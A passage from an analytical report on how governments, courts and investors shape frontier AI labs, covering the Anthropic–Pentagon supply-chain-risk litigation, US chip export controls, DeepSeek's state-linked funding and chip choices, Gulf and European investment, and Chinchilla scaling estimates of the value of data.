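The courts also reached opposite conclusions about free speech. Anthropic had to show that its public statements had caused the measures against it. Katsas concluded that the contract dispute had caused them, based on a timeline that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when the negotiations broke down.

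Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same weeks. The two limits had been in place for about two years, but nobody at the Pentagon called them a security risk until the argument had reached the press. In his memo, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth accused the company of arrogance and virtue-signalling.

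Both are probably partly right. Hegseth's ultimatum implied that Anthropic could avoid the designation by signing, which supports Katsas. But a disagreement over two clauses hardly explains why the government told the housing finance regulator to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Anthropic probably lost the Pentagon's business because it refused to sign, and its public criticism probably made the punishment much broader.

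The state has more control over AI labs if it punishes criticism as well as refusals to sign, because other labs may then keep quiet about dangers they see. If it punishes only refusals, a lab can criticise policy freely and lose one customer at worst. Lin cited a brief by 38 people who work on AI, who feared that the measures would discourage professional debate about the risks.

The courts disagreed about procedure too. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, because no real emergency prevented this. Katsas thought it was enough that the Pentagon notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it received the formal determination under Section 4713 on 19 March, 16 days after Hegseth signed it and 10 days after the company sued.

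### What each side could fairly say

The government's best argument is that an elected president and his appointees should decide how the country fights, because they answer to voters and Congress for the use of force and Amodei does not. A general planning an operation can't easily rely on a system whose maker has strong views on which missions are acceptable and can train those views into it. Michael also said that at a December meeting Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but only if the Pentagon called the company for permission in real time. If that is accurate, the requirement would have been a serious handicap in combat.

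*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a version of this case for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. His was the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. More than a dozen supported Anthropic, from groups as different as retired military officers and Catholic theologians.

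Anthropic's best answer is that the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and Lin's ruling left it free to do so. A buyer who dislikes a seller's terms is not normally entitled to label the seller a security threat. Anthropic also knew things the Pentagon didn't about where Claude was likely to fail. If Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough to launch weapons, that warning might have been useful to military commanders.

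The government replied that cancelling its own contract would not have removed Claude from products that other contractors had built with it. Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could handle subcontractors, and noted that Michael had not raised the problem in his memo. Katsas accepted that the Pentagon could prefer a "clean break" to examining each system separately. He also doubted that the label had done Anthropic much extra harm, since the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion after its exclusion.

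The argument from democratic accountability is strong, but it mainly supports the Pentagon's right to refuse Anthropic's terms. It gives much less support to the attempt to stop contractors from buying Claude for non-military work. It is also weaker for domestic surveillance than for weapons, because the government would be watching the voters who are supposed to hold it to account.

### Where the case stands

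For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude, and contractors can't use it in their work for the Pentagon. The government had to win only one of the two cases to impose these restrictions, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The D.C. Circuit's ruling did not revive Trump's order to other agencies or Hegseth's ban on all commerce.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to have either the same three judges or the full court rehear the case. Its main complaint, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, was that the majority had applied a law aimed at hostile foreigners to potentially every contractor. Foretek (2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court. That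 argument is surprising, because no court had interpreted the law before and the three judges split on it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

### The June order on foreign access

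On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which require a government licence before foreigners can receive goods, technology or access. In AI, the US government's best-known use of this power is to limit China's supply of chips.

The order concerned foreigners, but access ended for everyone, including Americans, probably because a developer can't easily tell which users are foreign. US export rules generally treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if that person is in the United States. An AI company may know a customer's payment details and network address, but it seldom knows the nationality of every user, especially when the customer is a large company with staff in many countries. Shutting the models off completely would then be the only quick way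 to be sure of complying. The controls were temporary, and access returned.

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it, reportedly played a part in alerting officials. If the report is right, a company with almost no formal control over Anthropic helped change who could use a frontier model by going to the government. Neither Hart's theory of ownership nor the usual version of resource dependence describes this kind of influence. But Amazon may have given officials information without asking them to shut the model down. It also sells access to Claude through its own cloud, so a shutdown could hurt its sales.

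The Pentagon threatened Anthropic and litigated for months, but ordinary customers could keep using Claude throughout. The Commerce Department's June order, by contrast, temporarily interrupted everyone's access to two models.

### Review before release

Trump also signed an executive order in June that set up voluntary government review of models before release, and OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-5.6 with the government's approval. In April, while its lawsuits were ongoing, Anthropic had similarly briefed senior officials from several agencies on Mythos before letting anyone outside the company use it.

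A voluntary review changes a decision only if the lab would otherwise have released the model sooner or to more people, which is hard for outsiders to establish. A lab may consult officials because it knows they can cut off access to a model, which would be a case of anticipated reactions. But it may also want the government's help in finding dangerous flaws, or want to be able to say later that officials saw no problem. Approval of the GPT-5.6 preview is therefore evidence that the government was involved in the release, but only weak evidence that it changed OpenAI's plans. A record of the release OpenAI had planned before it consulted officials would show whether it did.

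### What rivals agreed to

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide AI to the Pentagon, which it said included a "safety layer". In a memo to his staff that leaked a few days later, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer, but he knew what the Pentagon had been demanding.

Hegseth's January rule shows more clearly what suppliers were accepting. It required all new AI contracts to permit any lawful use, and he told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. A lab can sign such a contract and still train its model to be careful. But the law, rather than the lab, then sets the limits on permitted use, and the government has a large say in how the law is interpreted. This was Amodei's objection on surveillance.

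Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, they didn't threaten to resign in large numbers. Their support may have helped Anthropic in court, but there is little evidence that it changed what their employers were willing to sign.

In Emerson's terms, the rivals' willingness to sell made the Pentagon much less dependent on Anthropic. If all the leading labs had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to compel one of the labs. Once OpenAI was willing to sell, the Pentagon could do without Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal therefore limited the military's use of Claude but probably had much less effect on its use of AI overall.

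### Money, law or access?

The Pentagon contract gave the government very little financial power over Anthropic, which could easily afford to lose it, as Google could with Project Maven. Spread evenly over two years, the $200 million contract comes to $100 million a year, or about 2% of Anthropic's estimated 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in about $183 million a day, so the whole contract was worth slightly more than one day's revenue.

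The losses Anthropic feared were much larger, because they included business with other customers. Even $2 billion, the least that "several billion" could mean, would be ten times the value of the contract, so most of the threat came from the government's ability to frighten or forbid those customers. That ability depends on law, and the broadest part of it turned out to have no legal basis. But an unlawful order can do harm before a court stops it. Contractors and customers had 27 days between Hegseth's post and Lin's injunction to wonder whether they might lose their military work by buying Claude.

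Of the five decisions, the state clearly affected the one about who may use the system. It removed Claude from the Pentagon and, for a while, took two models away from everyone. The Pentagon had originally wanted to use Claude without restrictions, but it ended up not using most of Anthropic's products.

The US government failed to get Anthropic to drop two limits on the use of its models. Amodei refused despite the threat of a designation, and the company was still defending the refusal in court nine months later. But the government had already persuaded Anthropic to give up most of its other restrictions in negotiations, before anyone threatened the company, which was a larger concession than the publicity about the two remaining limits suggests.

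The disputes provide little evidence about the other decisions. Nothing in the court record suggests that the Pentagon changed which capabilities Anthropic pursued or how fast it trained new models. An interruption like the one in June could slow a lab down if it lasted long enough to cut revenue, but a short one probably would not. The disease-control agency got Anthropic to deal with unwanted refusals simply by being a dissatisfied customer. Trump's separate order on political bias is a more direct attempt to influence what models say.

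Control over access seems to be the government's strongest means of influence, because it can stop a lab from serving customers who have no complaint about the lab. Money was the weakest, and the proposals for Washington to buy shares in the labs would not necessarily change that. The Defense Production Act might be stronger than either. Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic serve the military without limits, but he never did, so no court has ruled on whether he could. The two limits existed only in the contract, so he might not have needed Anthropic to retrain Claude.

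Anthropic's ability to hold out also depended on judges. Lin blocked the broadest measures 17 days after the company sued, but the D.C. Circuit refused to block the designation it was reviewing. If Lin had refused too, Anthropic would have faced months of lost business and nervous suppliers while it waited for a ruling, and the founders might have had to reconsider those two clauses.

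## State capital and official guidance in China, the Gulf, India and Europe

When the US government tried to change Anthropic's terms, Anthropic sued, and two courts published their findings. No Chinese lab is known to have done anything similar, so the evidence on China comes mainly from company registries, procurement records and anonymous sources in news reports. DeepSeek is the most useful case because it had no state shareholder until June 2026, so anything officials obtained from it before then did not come through ownership.

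### Small shares, party organisations and content rules

A golden share is a small or single share that carries a veto or other special rights. In China it is usually a 1% stake in a subsidiary, with a seat on its board. A state-backed company took such a stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021, and a fund linked to the internet regulator took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. Alibaba builds its Qwen models in its cloud business, so a director of the media subsidiary has no formal say over them. These stakes may help officials influence what the two companies publish, but neither has a known connection to a decision about a frontier model.

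The Chinese Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation in any company where three or more party members work, and company law requires the company to support its activities. The organisation takes part in major decisions at state-owned companies, but at private ones its formal job is mainly to see that the company follows the law and party policy, so its formal control is weak. Its actual control is harder to judge, because the party secretary is often one of the company's own managers. If he objected to a model release, outsiders could not tell whether he was speaking for the party or for himself.

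Content rules have had a more visible effect. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required any service open to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". A developer whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. For the assessment, a technical standard from February 2024 requires the developer to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The developer must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set. It may refuse no more than 5% of the second, so a developer cannot pass by making it refuse everything political.

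DeepSeek's chatbot refused to discuss Tiananmen in January 2025, almost a year and a half before the company had a state investor. Customers probably didn't ask for this, since BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* suggests that censorship may hold back the company's growth. The rules on what DeepSeek's chatbot can say also apply to Alibaba and Z.ai, which have quite different owners. So the state uses regulation to determine part of what Chinese labs train their models to say.

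### DeepSeek's first outside money

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI unit of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had started with two classmates. High-Flyer paid for the lab until 2026, though state funds had shown interest long before then, according to CNA's *DeepSeek's outside funding draws interest from Alibaba, Chinese state funds* (February 2025). Liang seems to have raised outside money mainly to keep his staff. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) lists researchers who had left for Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent, and explains that DeepSeek could not price employees' stock options until investors had valued the company.

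The first round closed in June 2026 and raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). The main investors got very different terms.

| Investor | Billion yuan | Votes | Five-year lock-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | Controls the company | Not reported |
| Tencent | 10 | None | Yes |
| CATL (batteries) | 5 | None | Yes |
| JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital | About 3 each | None | Yes |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund (state) | About 1 | Yes | No |

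The private investors put money into a partnership that Liang manages, while the state fund bought its shares in DeepSeek directly. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* attributes the fund's special terms to The Information and says Reuters could not verify them. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* separately confirms the direct investment, citing people familiar with the deal.

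The fund's $150 million bought about 0.3% of DeepSeek, which is worth more than $50 billion, so unless the fund also got a veto that nobody has reported, Liang can ignore its vote. CIW's conclusion that a company doing business with DeepSeek is now really dealing with both Liang and Beijing therefore seems too strong. The fund probably gained information, because a shareholder with votes can attend meetings and ask about plans. According to Mint, the fund at one point planned to lead the round. Mint doesn't say who scaled that plan down, but Liang had a reason to want a small state investor if he feared interference.

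Many Chinese fund managers are wary of state money. In Colonnelli, Li and Liu's *Investing with the Government* (2023), 688 managers of Chinese venture and private equity funds rated invented profiles of possible investors. They knew the profiles were invented, but had a reason to answer honestly because their ratings could help the researchers' partner match them with real investors. SCCEI's *Do China’s Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, a Stanford summary of the experiment, reports that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid government money. Managers disliked central government investors most and were roughly neutral about local ones. The best-performing private firms disliked state money more than others did, and managers named political interference as its main drawback. The experiment did not survey heads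 of AI labs, though Liang spent most of his career running a fund.

State investors became more important in DeepSeek's second round, which raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) in autumn 2026. BGR reports that 27% of that money was state-owned. *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives a valuation of $86 billion, which means DeepSeek sold about 17% of the company in the round and state investors bought between 4% and 5%. Liang's stake fell from 81.65% to 67.4%. Chinese company law requires two thirds of the votes to amend a company's articles or approve a merger, so if his votes match his stake, he narrowly keeps the power to do both alone. DeepSeek is preparing for a possible stock market listing in 2027, and selling many more shares would take him below two thirds unless his shares carried extra votes.

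Private investors may have had more influence than the state fund, even without votes. Some pushed DeepSeek to find more ways to charge for its products, and the company has been expanding its teams for AI agents, which could bring in revenue. But it may have done so without investor pressure, since agents are an obvious thing for any lab to build in 2026. Liang also promised investors that he would keep pursuing artificial general intelligence and publishing open models.

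### Whose chips DeepSeek uses

Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to buy domestic chips. DeepSeek has partly done so, but reports about this differ in their claims and sources.

The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on insiders, that DeepSeek tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers in 2025 while developing its next flagship model. The results reportedly weren't good enough, so it switched to allegedly smuggled Nvidia chips for some of the training. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, which American rules bar from China. The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* notes that the official would not say how the government got this information. An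 American official has an interest in accusing DeepSeek of breaking the rules, but the insiders' account is consistent with the accusation.

That month, two other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, but not Nvidia or AMD, several weeks' early access to the model, V4. Labs usually share new models with the leading chipmakers so that the software runs well on their hardware, and DeepSeek had worked closely with Nvidia before. An industry analyst quoted in Business Day's *DeepSeek keeps latest AI model under its hat* (2026) thought the change was probably part of a government strategy, but Reuters could not establish the reason.

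When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it said the model could run on Huawei chips. Running a model for customers takes less computing power than training it. Two people in the chip industry said DeepSeek had still trained V4 on Nvidia chips, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*. It might have done so legally, since Chinese companies could then rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

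In June, Shenzhen's government announced that about 1,000 Huawei chips had handled the later training of a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters. A team led by Huawei did this work, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, so the announcement gives little information about which chips DeepSeek itself uses. The city also had a reason to publicise the work, because Huawei is based there.

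The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports, citing two people, that Liang has since told investors that training on domestic chips is a major priority. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese newspaper's report, based on several industry sources, that DeepSeek will use them for its next model. These plans could fail, as the 2025 attempt did.

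The state's investment can't explain most of this, because Huawei got early access to V4 four months before the state fund bought its shares. Official guidance might explain it, but that guidance evidently had limits, since DeepSeek went back to Nvidia when the domestic chips performed badly. If DeepSeek tried those chips because officials wanted it to, the guidance also slowed its development somewhat.

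DeepSeek also had its own reasons to prepare for Huawei chips, because Washington could cut off its access to American ones. In Emerson's terms, switching would shift some of its dependence from a supplier that the US government controls to one that the Chinese government can influence. Both governments are pushing DeepSeek toward Huawei, so their effects are hard to separate. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a less advanced chip than Blackwell, but none had arrived by the following spring because of American conditions and Beijing's preference for domestic chips. If both governments let DeepSeek buy H200s freely, its choice of chips would show how much the guidance had mattered.

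### Permission to leave, and permission to sell

In March 2025 Chinese officials advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval for any foreign trip. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank, according to anonymous sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that some spouses and children now need approval too. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes separate rules, in force since 15 September, that allow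 exit bans on people officials consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security.

These curbs weaken researchers' bargaining power by making it harder to leave for a foreign lab. They don't restrict moves to domestic rivals, where the departing DeepSeek researchers went. The curbs might eventually change what labs build, for example if ambitious engineers leave China early in their careers to avoid them, but no report so far connects the curbs to any of the five decisions.

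Officials can also stop the sale of a company. Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI agent company that started in China and moved to Singapore. The Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase, and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during its investigation. In Hart's terms, a government that can block a sale has some influence over who holds the residual rights of control, even if it owns no shares. Manus doesn't build frontier models, but DeepSeek or Moonshot would presumably face at least as much resistance if they tried to sell to an American company.

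Regulators may also limit how Chinese labs use foreign models. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays a report that China's internet regulator is checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot passed their users' prompts to Claude.

### What police purchases did to facial-recognition companies

A state can also steer technology by buying it. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this with Chinese facial recognition. They combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with almost three million government contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 companies. They asked whether police bought more AI after local unrest, whether the purchases reduced later unrest, and whether the sellers became more innovative.

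When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely changed before the unrest, so police were probably reacting to it, but something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which can affect whether a protest happens but has little other reason to affect police contracts. Unrest that the weather helped to predict had a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38. That estimate depends partly on how the data were randomly divided. The median over 100 random divisions was 0.24, so the true effect may be closer to 0.2.

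To test whether police AI suppressed unrest, the researchers compared how prefectures responded to weather that usually favours protest. A one-unit increase in favourable weather raised unrest by about 0.92 units in prefectures with an average stock of police AI, and by about 0.69 units, a quarter less, where the stock was one standard deviation larger. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that police use caused the reduction. The effect on unrest is less certain than the result on purchases, because it is only just statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

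Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Part of the reason may be that police work gave them access to government data as well as money.

So the Chinese state influenced which products these companies developed by buying from them, much as Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change would predict. This finding is hard to apply to DeepSeek or Moonshot because the study covers facial recognition before the rise of large language models, and it counts new products, which Beraja and colleagues acknowledge are mostly small inventions. Police also need a general chatbot much less than a system that recognises faces. By 2024, the Chinese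 government was spending about $5.6 billion a year on all kinds of AI, roughly a third of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026.

### Government funds as early investors

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces investments by 1,863 government funds through up to four layers of other funds to the companies that received the money. Between 2000 and 2023, these funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies. A government agency normally runs each fund and can veto its investments.

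Government funds put 23% of their money into AI, only slightly more than the 21% from private funds, but they chose different companies. At the time of investment, companies with private backing had produced three times as much software as those with government backing. The government-backed companies then grew faster, increasing their output by about 500% by the end of 2023. They had started from a much smaller base, however, and the privately backed companies still finished with more software.

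Of the 4,115 companies that received both government and private money, about 71% received government money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the money had come through another fund. They seem to have treated that choice as a sign of official favour or quality, particularly for companies with little software to show, so a government could steer much more money than it spends.

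The study is descriptive, so it can't establish that government money caused the growth or attracted the private investors. Beraja and colleagues identified AI companies by searching business registrations for words such as "automation" and "big data". This produced 1.4 million companies, and very few of them can be developing frontier models. A fund that can refuse to invest in a company may have no say in what the company does after it invests, and the study didn't measure whether the funds had that influence.

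High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, and the state invested only after the company had become famous, the reverse of the usual order. By 2025, Z.ai had taken money from several city governments' funds while DeepSeek still had no state money, yet both labs published the weights of their main models. This suggests that state money had little to do with the decision to publish, though two companies are only weak evidence.

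### How Washington steers Chinese labs

US policy may have affected the pace of Chinese labs more than Beijing's has. Liang anticipated the American export controls. According to BGR, High-Flyer stockpiled Nvidia chips before the controls took effect in 2022, and DeepSeek later used them. At a conference, Justin Lin, then of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at no more than 20%, and leading Chinese researchers there blamed their hardware. The Business Times also describes DeepSeek and Moonshot designing their systems around the chip shortage instead of waiting for it to end.

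For years, US export controls had a large gap because they covered chips sent to China but not the same chips rented by Chinese labs in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Because the rule regulates the supply of chips, the US government can restrict a Chinese lab's training without having authority over the lab.

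Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in a November article in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This forecast assumes the worst case, since the government may grant some licences and some data centres may evade the rule. But if it is even half right, an American regulation will have changed one of the five decisions at a Chinese lab by more than any Chinese measure is known to have done. A longer gap between Moonshot's next releases, with no similar delay at labs that own enough chips, would be good evidence of this effect.

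Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that such controls reduce American influence in the long run, because Chinese labs will switch to Chinese chips. Chinese chipmakers already have 41% of China's AI chip market, according to The Decoder. Huang has an obvious interest in selling to China, but DeepSeek's plans for its next model fit his argument. However, Huawei may take years to catch up. In 2026 it planned to release a new training chip and expected to need another year after that to match Nvidia's current products. Its manufacturer was also struggling with defects.

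### What Gulf, Indian and French money came with

Gulf governments have invested directly in American frontier labs. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in xAI and Anthropic. An Abu Dhabi state company also bought some of the non-voting Anthropic shares that the failed crypto exchange FTX had to sell in 2024. The terms of the other investments are mostly private, but formal control remains with OpenAI's foundation, Musk at xAI, and Anthropic's founders and trust.

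An investor could still influence a lab that hopes to get more money from it later. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek Gulf investment, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wanted purely financial investment and opposed building the most important data centres in the region. He also worried that the hope of further money would give the investors some soft power and make their requests harder to refuse. The memo is unusually direct evidence that a lab's chief executive considered how a funder might influence him, but it does not show that he changed a decision as a result. The risk he described has probably shrunk, because Anthropic's suppliers and public shareholders have since provided far more money than any Gulf fund.

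India's government may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support, including money and access to computing power under the national AI programme. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) treats the principle as more important than the size of the stake, and also counts subsidies, export controls and government contracts as steps towards nationalisation. That definition is too broad to be useful here because it groups owning part of a lab with restricting its chips. If the government takes the stake without special rights, its control over computing power would probably give it more influence than its shares, since Sarvam could not easily replace subsidised chips.

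France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, has joined several of Mistral's funding rounds without leading any. In the largest round, in September 2025, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion raised and received about 11% of the company and a seat on an advisory committee. Any conditions attached to Bpifrance's smaller investment are not public, but they evidently did not require much safety disclosure, since Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's index.

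## Whether holding data decides who can build the best models

If only the holders of certain data could build the best models, they would have more influence over frontier AI than most shareholders or regulators. Those who think data is this decisive usually argue that a company with more users collects more data, trains a better model and attracts still more users, until nobody can catch up.

The argument is strongest for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent tries several changes, the program's tests pass or fail, and the programmer keeps or discards the result. The AI company gets a realistic task, a record of the attempts and a grade, which is what reinforcement learning needs. A rival without customers has to pay people to invent such tasks. The OECD lists these feedback loops among the risks to competition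 in AI and warns that a few companies could become gatekeepers, as happened with search engines and social media.

Such a loop can level off or keep growing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gets 10% more users than its rival, and that their data improve its model enough to attract another 3%. Those users bring in another 0.9%, and so on, until the lead settles at about 14%. If the first 10% had attracted another 12%, the next round would have added 14.4%, and the lead would have kept growing. The outcome depends on how much usable data people supply, how much a model gains from it, and how readily customers switch.

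### From users to data, and back to users

A lot of what users type never becomes training data. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on most business customers' data by default. In August 2025 Anthropic announced it would start training on consumers' chats and coding sessions unless they opted out, so it evidently considers this data useful. But DeepSeek had few users when it built the model that made it famous in January 2025. Meta had billions of people on its social networks, yet for years the models it gave away trailed the best.

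The last link, from a better model to more users, seems real but short-lived. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of language model developers the OECD tracks rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active models from 22 to 453. A developer seldom offers the best performance for its price for more than a few months, so many of the newcomers must have caught up without a large number of users. The OECD still expects the risks to grow. A company that has built an agent into its computer systems will find it harder to switch than someone who only chats with a model.

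### What twice as much text is worth

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a formula for how a model's performance in pretraining depends on its size and the amount of data it is trained on. The formula is named after Chinchilla, a model they trained to test their conclusions.

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The better a model predicts text, the lower its loss. N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly. A and α describe how loss falls as the model grows, and B and β describe how it falls as the data grow. The researchers estimated all five constants from more than 400 training runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the published values as about 410.7 for B and 0.28 for β.

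The data term, 410.7/D^β, is about 0.094 with 10 trillion tokens and 0.077 with 20 trillion, so doubling the data lowers the loss by 0.017. For a model with a trillion parameters, using the published values of 1.69 for E, 406.4 for A and 0.34 for α, the total loss falls from about 1.818 to 1.801, or by less than 1%. Going from 1 to 2 trillion tokens would lower it by about 0.032, so a company that is behind gains more from doubling its data than the leader does. Small changes in loss can still make a noticeable difference to what a model can do.

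A lab can also make up for missing data with compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. With these constants, a lab with 10 trillion tokens could match the loss of the trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion, but its model would need about 7.3 times as many parameters. That model would take about 3.6 times as much compute to train and would also cost more to run.

That estimate of the extra compute needed may be much too high. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants from 240 of the original results, which they read off a published graph. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the original study's lead authors confirmed, and that rounding β had made the errors worse. Their values, about 2,085 for B and 0.366 for β, give a data term of 0.037 for 10 trillion tokens and 0.028 for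 20 trillion. The lab with half the data would then need only about 1.2 times as much compute to catch up. Both calculations extrapolate far beyond the original runs, which used at most 500 billion tokens.

Chinchilla made text more valuable at first. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind's results suggested that about 20 was better. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that changing this ratio was equivalent to having 1.75 to 4 times as much compute, depending on the size of the model. Developers now often go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because the extra text improves a small model while keeping it cheap to run.

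But the formula covers only pretraining, and labs have moved towards synthetic data, which models generate, and reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best models' scores began improving 90% faster in April 2024. Reasoning models appeared and labs began to rely more on reinforcement learning at roughly that time, while the supply of human writing did not suddenly grow.

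### What police cameras were worth

The best causal evidence that access to data matters comes from Chinese facial recognition. The research on police purchases and protests found that companies produced more software after winning police contracts, but the police gave them money and contacts as well as data. To isolate the effect of the data, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, compared data-rich police contracts with data-poor ones. They counted a contract as data-rich if the local government had bought more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, because more cameras record the same face more often, which makes better training material.

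The researchers used much the same company and contract records as the research on protests. They compared each company's output before and after its first police contract, and tested whether output rose more when the contract was rich in data. This is a triple-differences design, because it uses differences over time, between companies and between types of contract.

| Extra software products three years after the first police contract | For commercial customers | For government |
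|---|---|---|
| After a data-poor contract | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| After a data-rich contract | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Difference | 1.9 (20.2% of earlier output) | 2.9 (51.9% of earlier output) |

The commercial result is more interesting because it suggests that data or software from police work helped companies sell to shops and other private customers. Its margin of error runs from about 0.8 to 2.9 products. Most of the growth occurred whether a contract was data-rich or data-poor, so money, contacts and ordinary expansion probably explain more of it than the camera data does, although even data-poor contracts supplied some data.

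Companies with data-rich contracts were older and better funded to begin with, which could have produced the difference. But the two groups' output had not diverged before the contracts, and adjusting for age, funding and earlier output barely changed the result. Beraja and colleagues also found that data-rich contracts attracted more bidders and lower bids, presumably because companies expected to profit from the data. One weakness is that the program that sorted software by type of customer was right only 72% of the time. Counting only major releases gave much the same result.

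The police had a kind of data that no company could collect for itself. Language models learn mainly from text that many companies can copy or buy, so a government would find it harder to favour one lab by giving it data, though state-produced text can still affect models' output. A government might be able to give a similar advantage to a lab that needed medical or tax records, but no leading general-purpose model is known to depend on them.

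### Learning from a rival's model

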